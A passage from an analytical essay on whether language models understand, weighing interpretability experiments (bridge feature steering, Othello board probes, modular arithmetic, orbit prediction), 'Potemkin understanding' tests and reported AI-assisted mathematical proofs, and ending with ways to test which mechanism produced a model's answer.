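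Templeton and colleagues tested the feature's effects by holding its activation at ten times the normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude had previously answered that it was an AI and had none. With the feature held at this level, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and suspension cables.

This proves that the feature can affect the output. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model uses it to represent the bridge. They are probably right, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. It made the feature ten times as active as its normal maximum, and the patching illusion shows that an artificial change can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The change also made Claude's answers worse, whereas the criterion is about what makes them right. A more direct test would be to switch the feature off and ask Claude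 to name the orange bridge in San Francisco. If Claude failed but could still answer questions about the Brooklyn Bridge, the feature would meet both parts of the criterion.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs change to that player's colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of the moves so far doesn't directly show who holds which square.

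Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on such lists, without showing it a board or the rules. They left out every game that began with one particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games, but the model still proposed legal moves in those games.

Li compares the model to a crow outside a window while two people play a board game and call out their moves. One day the crow starts calling out legal moves too. The players find seeds on its perch, laid out like the board. They rearrange the seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

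The researchers used probes to search for a representation of the Othello board inside the model. Linear probes couldn't distinguish black squares from white ones, but more complex probes could, with error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes work almost perfectly when the squares are labelled "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, instead of black and white.

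Both teams also altered the model's internal representation of the board by changing the activations that stood for a disc. The model then proposed moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is better evidence than the amplified bridge feature, because the rules of Othello determine in advance which moves the change should make legal. The experiment also shows why the model succeeds, since anyone who knows the board can work out the legal moves.

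The model uses more than the board. Towards the end of a game, it seems to rely on the board less, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough when few squares are left. Other researchers found neurons that track how far the game has progressed and make edge moves more likely late in the game. Beckmann and Queloz also warn that Othello is a small, closed world, so a model that can track an Othello board may not track much else.

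### From memorised sums to a general rule

Nanda and colleagues trained another small network to add on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is one full turn plus 13. They trained it on some of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

A neural network trained to do sums soon got every training sum right but did badly on new ones, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on new ones shot up to nearly 100 per cent. This happened only when the researchers penalised large parameters, which meant a high penalty for storing thousands of separate sums.

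The network had learned to turn each number into an angle. Each unit is 1/113 of a full turn, so adding two numbers means adding two angles, and a total above 113 wraps round by itself. The network combined the angles using standard formulas such as

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

It then gave every possible answer c a score, which is roughly

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

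where a and b are the numbers to add and k is how many times faster than the basic clock a given clock turns. The network used five values of k. Two are enough to show why it needs more than one. With k = 1 and k = 20, the scores for 55 + 71 are:

| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

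The slow clock gives almost the same reading for 13 and 14, and the fast one gives almost the same reading for 13 and 30, but the two readings together clearly favour 13.

The researchers tracked how the rule developed by switching off its circuit at various points in training and measuring how well the network performed from memory alone. They also switched off everything else and tested the circuit by itself. The circuit had formed before accuracy on new sums peaked. Accuracy peaked only as the penalty removed the memorised sums, so someone who watched only the network's answers would have noticed the change late.

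The cause of an answer can therefore change while the answer stays the same. If 55 + 71 was one of the training sums, the network answered 13 early in training because it had memorised the answer to that sum, and later because it calculated the answer by adding two angles.

Beckmann and Queloz say that the final network meets the main conditions philosophers set for understanding why something is so. It relies on geometric facts, brings many sums under one rule and applies the rule to new cases. But a pocket calculator does the same, and few people think that it understands arithmetic. One can reply that the network learned its rule, whereas an engineer put the rule into the calculator, but this difference in origin doesn't affect what either can do with the rule.

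The network also can't switch to a clock with 12 hours, though a student who understood the idea could. Beckmann and Queloz accept this limit and call the network's understanding "crystallised", as opposed to the "fluid" kind that lets someone work out a new rule for a new sort of problem.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A network can also become very good at a task without learning the principle behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated records of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted where the planets would go next almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

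The researchers then trained it a little further, to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between planet and sun, and G is a constant. A network that had worked out this law from the orbits should need only a few examples. Instead it predicted the forces badly. When the researchers searched for formulas that fitted its predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), in which distance doesn't appear at all, although doubling the distance should cut the force to a quarter. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities did lead them to Newton's law every time, so the search method wasn't to blame.

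Vafa and colleagues compare the network to Kepler, who could predict where the planets would be but couldn't explain why they moved that way. The comparison may overstate what the network learned, since Kepler's laws, unlike the network's, are the same for every planet.

The researchers also gave Othello networks new yes-or-no questions whose answers depended only on the board. A network that relies on the state of the board should give the same answer for any two games that have reached the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the design behind most language models) scored 0.703 after learning to play and 0.708 without learning. Four other designs scored higher after learning to play than without it, but none scored above 0.7. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, its boards often had squares wrong but still gave the right set of legal moves, so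 it had recovered "enough of" the board to play.

This does not contradict the earlier Othello experiments, which tested something different. The interventions showed that a model used its internal representation of the board to choose legal moves. Vafa and colleagues showed that such a representation may help little with other tasks, such as learning to identify which player has more discs.

The method is also limited because further training changes a network's parameters, so a poor result may mean that the network couldn't easily reuse what it had learned. This network was trained only to predict positions, which didn't particularly require it to represent forces. It was also small and trained only on coordinates, while a large language model's training data includes Newton's laws. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether language models understand gravity, but strong evidence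 that nearly perfect predictions don't show that a network has learned the law behind them.

### Models that define a concept and misapply it

OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this pattern after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

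The argument is that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. A few good questions can therefore show whether a person has understood. If models misunderstand in ways that people never do, they can pass the same exam without understanding, so their results are weaker evidence of understanding than a person's.

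To find out how often this happens, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had correctly defined.

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
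| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something to make it an example, or stop it being one | 0.40 | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the actual share of errors to get the first rate, so that guessing would score 1. This is defensible for a question with two possible answers, but readers can easily misread 0.55 as meaning that the models were wrong more than half the time.

The assumption about people is also doubtful. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and the researchers didn't give the tasks to people for comparison. Some of the answers treated as correct were matters of judgement, such as whether an internet forum post showed a particular psychological bias.

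Mancoridis and colleagues checked whether a harder initial test would better identify models that understand a concept. They required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, which helped only a little. But they then counted a model as understanding the concept only if it answered all ten further questions correctly, and a model with 95 per cent accuracy would do that only about 60 per cent of the time.

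Even so, a model that defines a concept correctly 94 per cent of the time but misjudges more than a quarter of the examples has a real weakness. A user who reads a correct definition in a model's explanation shouldn't assume that the model applied it to their case.

### How far the failures persist

The models Mancoridis and colleagues tested are old now, and the results suggest that some of the problem has shrunk. The researchers asked each model to write an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to judge whether it was one. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent about 32 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before answering.

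A second automatic test was less encouraging. The models wrote new questions, answered them and marked the answers, and o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o. This test may be less reliable, because each model also had to write slightly wrong answers for itself to mark, and some of those may not have been clearly wrong.

Tests of whether models can track other people's beliefs have a similar history. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, report that GPT-3 seemed to match nine-year-olds on standard false-belief puzzles, but that models did much worse after another researcher made small changes to the puzzles. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering are more consistent. Their advantage was largest on a test that gives credit only if a model gets every question of a given type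 right.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) reports the most demanding recent test. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read everyday descriptions of events in worlds whose laws of physics differ from ours. They had to work out the laws, state them precisely, predict new cases and review their own work. In one world, force equals mass times velocity, so a steady push of 6 on a mass of 2 gives a steady speed of 3, whereas in our world the object would keep speeding up.

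In that world, 6 of 15 runs passed every required stage, as did 6 of 15 in a world that followed Aristotle's physics. In the most complicated world, with new laws in four areas, none of the 15 runs did. The standard was strict, since a model with a 74 per cent chance of passing each of three stages would pass all three only about 40 per cent of the time. In the most complicated world, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they went back to the ordinary laws of physics. When a run contained a mistake, the model missed it in its own review at least two thirds of the time.

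None of these three is its developer's newest model, and the pass rates may already be out of date. But the pattern resembles Gemma's mistake with "max" and "min", when it relied on the familiar names more than on what the code did. The crude contradictions of 2024 seem to have become much rarer, but models as recent as mid-2026 could still apply a familiar rule when a question required a different one.

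### Two mathematical results from late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can differ from a known estimate. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day.

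On 2 December, Anthropic released a counterexample to the invariant subspace conjecture, found by an internal Claude model. The conjecture says that every operation transforming the points of an infinite-dimensional space keeps some smaller part of the space, other than the single point zero, within itself. Claude constructed an operation that doesn't. Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026) points out that the paper is only five pages long. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the formal version passed three separate proof checkers and states the original problem, not an easier one.

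These results show that models do more than repeat what they have read. Claude could not have memorised the proofs, because nobody had proved either result before. A machine like Block's, whose programmers list every reply in advance, could have contained the proofs only if its programmers had already found them. A proof checker also detects any gap in a proof, however fluently the proof is written.

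Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says that for decades people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as a sign of very advanced AI. He is replying to the possible objection that AI companies pick out the famous problems that happen to be easy for AI.

If understanding means grasping a subject and applying it to new cases, the results are the best evidence of it so far. A number theorist quoted in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) said the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But the proof is weaker evidence than the counterexample of what Claude can do alone, because Alpöge spent months guiding the work. By his own account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he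 began in a simpler mathematical setting and directed the search from there, while Claude contributed one of the key ideas near the end.

The model has to be good at choosing which steps to try, because there are far too many possible proofs for blind trial and error to find one of this kind. This limits how much of the success a sceptic could attribute to the proof checker, which lets a system try many steps and keep those that pass.

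Proving a theorem about primes doesn't show that a model meets other criteria of understanding. The theorem isn't about causes, so proving it doesn't show whether the model knows what would happen to a patient without treatment. It also doesn't show that the model feels anything.

A model's success on hard problems also doesn't guarantee that it will answer easy questions correctly. If a person proved the Riemann hypothesis unaided, we could assume they could do fractions. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that we can't simply make the same inference from a model's exam results, because its abilities may not depend on one another as ours do.

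The proofs also don't necessarily help people understand. Torres notes that the checks establish that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis but don't explain the proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that, according to Alpöge, a written version runs to about 60,000 pages. Other AI proofs may be easier to understand. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that experts have unpacked an AI proof of a related, weaker statement.

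A mathematician who follows every line of a model's proof learns why the theorem is true, but not what led the model to write that proof. Claude's construction is a good reason to reject the invariant subspace conjecture, but explaining what caused Claude to try it would require facts about Claude's activations and training.

### Explaining an answer by saying that the model understood

The general and shallow mechanisms that Beckmann and Queloz find in language models often run in parallel and both contribute to the same answer. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make every sport more likely, including football. Separately, the name makes "basketball" more likely and the alternatives less likely.

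Researchers can partly separate the two sorts. Merullo and colleagues removed the parameters that matter for only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but could still reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given nearly as well as before.

A model can also have a general mechanism that other mechanisms override. Researchers found a circuit that detects whether an argument is logically valid, regardless of its subject. But other mechanisms respond to whether the argument's statements are believable, and they can outweigh the circuit. The models were more likely to accept an argument concluding that apples are fruits than an equally valid one concluding that some apples are institutions.

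Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people take shortcuts too, but they think the difference is that people can notice a shortcut and override it in favour of a simpler, more general principle. Models that reason before answering may be able to do some of this, which would fit o3-mini's low rate of self-contradiction. However, the weak self-reviews in Zhang's experiment suggest they don't do it reliably.

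Someone who says that a model gave the right answer because it understood the question is therefore making a claim about which mechanism was responsible. One good answer can't support that claim if a shortcut would have produced the same answer. Suppose a model says that a valid and believable argument is valid. Its logic circuit and its sense of what is believable both point to "valid", so the user can't tell which of them mattered. They can find out by changing one thing at a time:

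| Argument | If logic decides | If believability decides |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | "Valid" | "Valid" |
| Valid, unbelievable | "Valid" | "Invalid" |
| Invalid, believable | "Invalid" | "Valid" |

For the last row, the user could try "All apples are fruits. Some fruits are red. So some apples are red." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, since the red fruits might all be cherries.

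The doctor who asked about the asthmatic patient can do the same by asking a few times without the sentence about the worried family, then a few times with that sentence but without the asthma. If the advice to admit the patient changes only when the asthma is missing, the doctor can say that the asthma made the difference in this case. That tells them more about the advice than "the model understood" would, and it doesn't require them to decide whether the model understands medicine.
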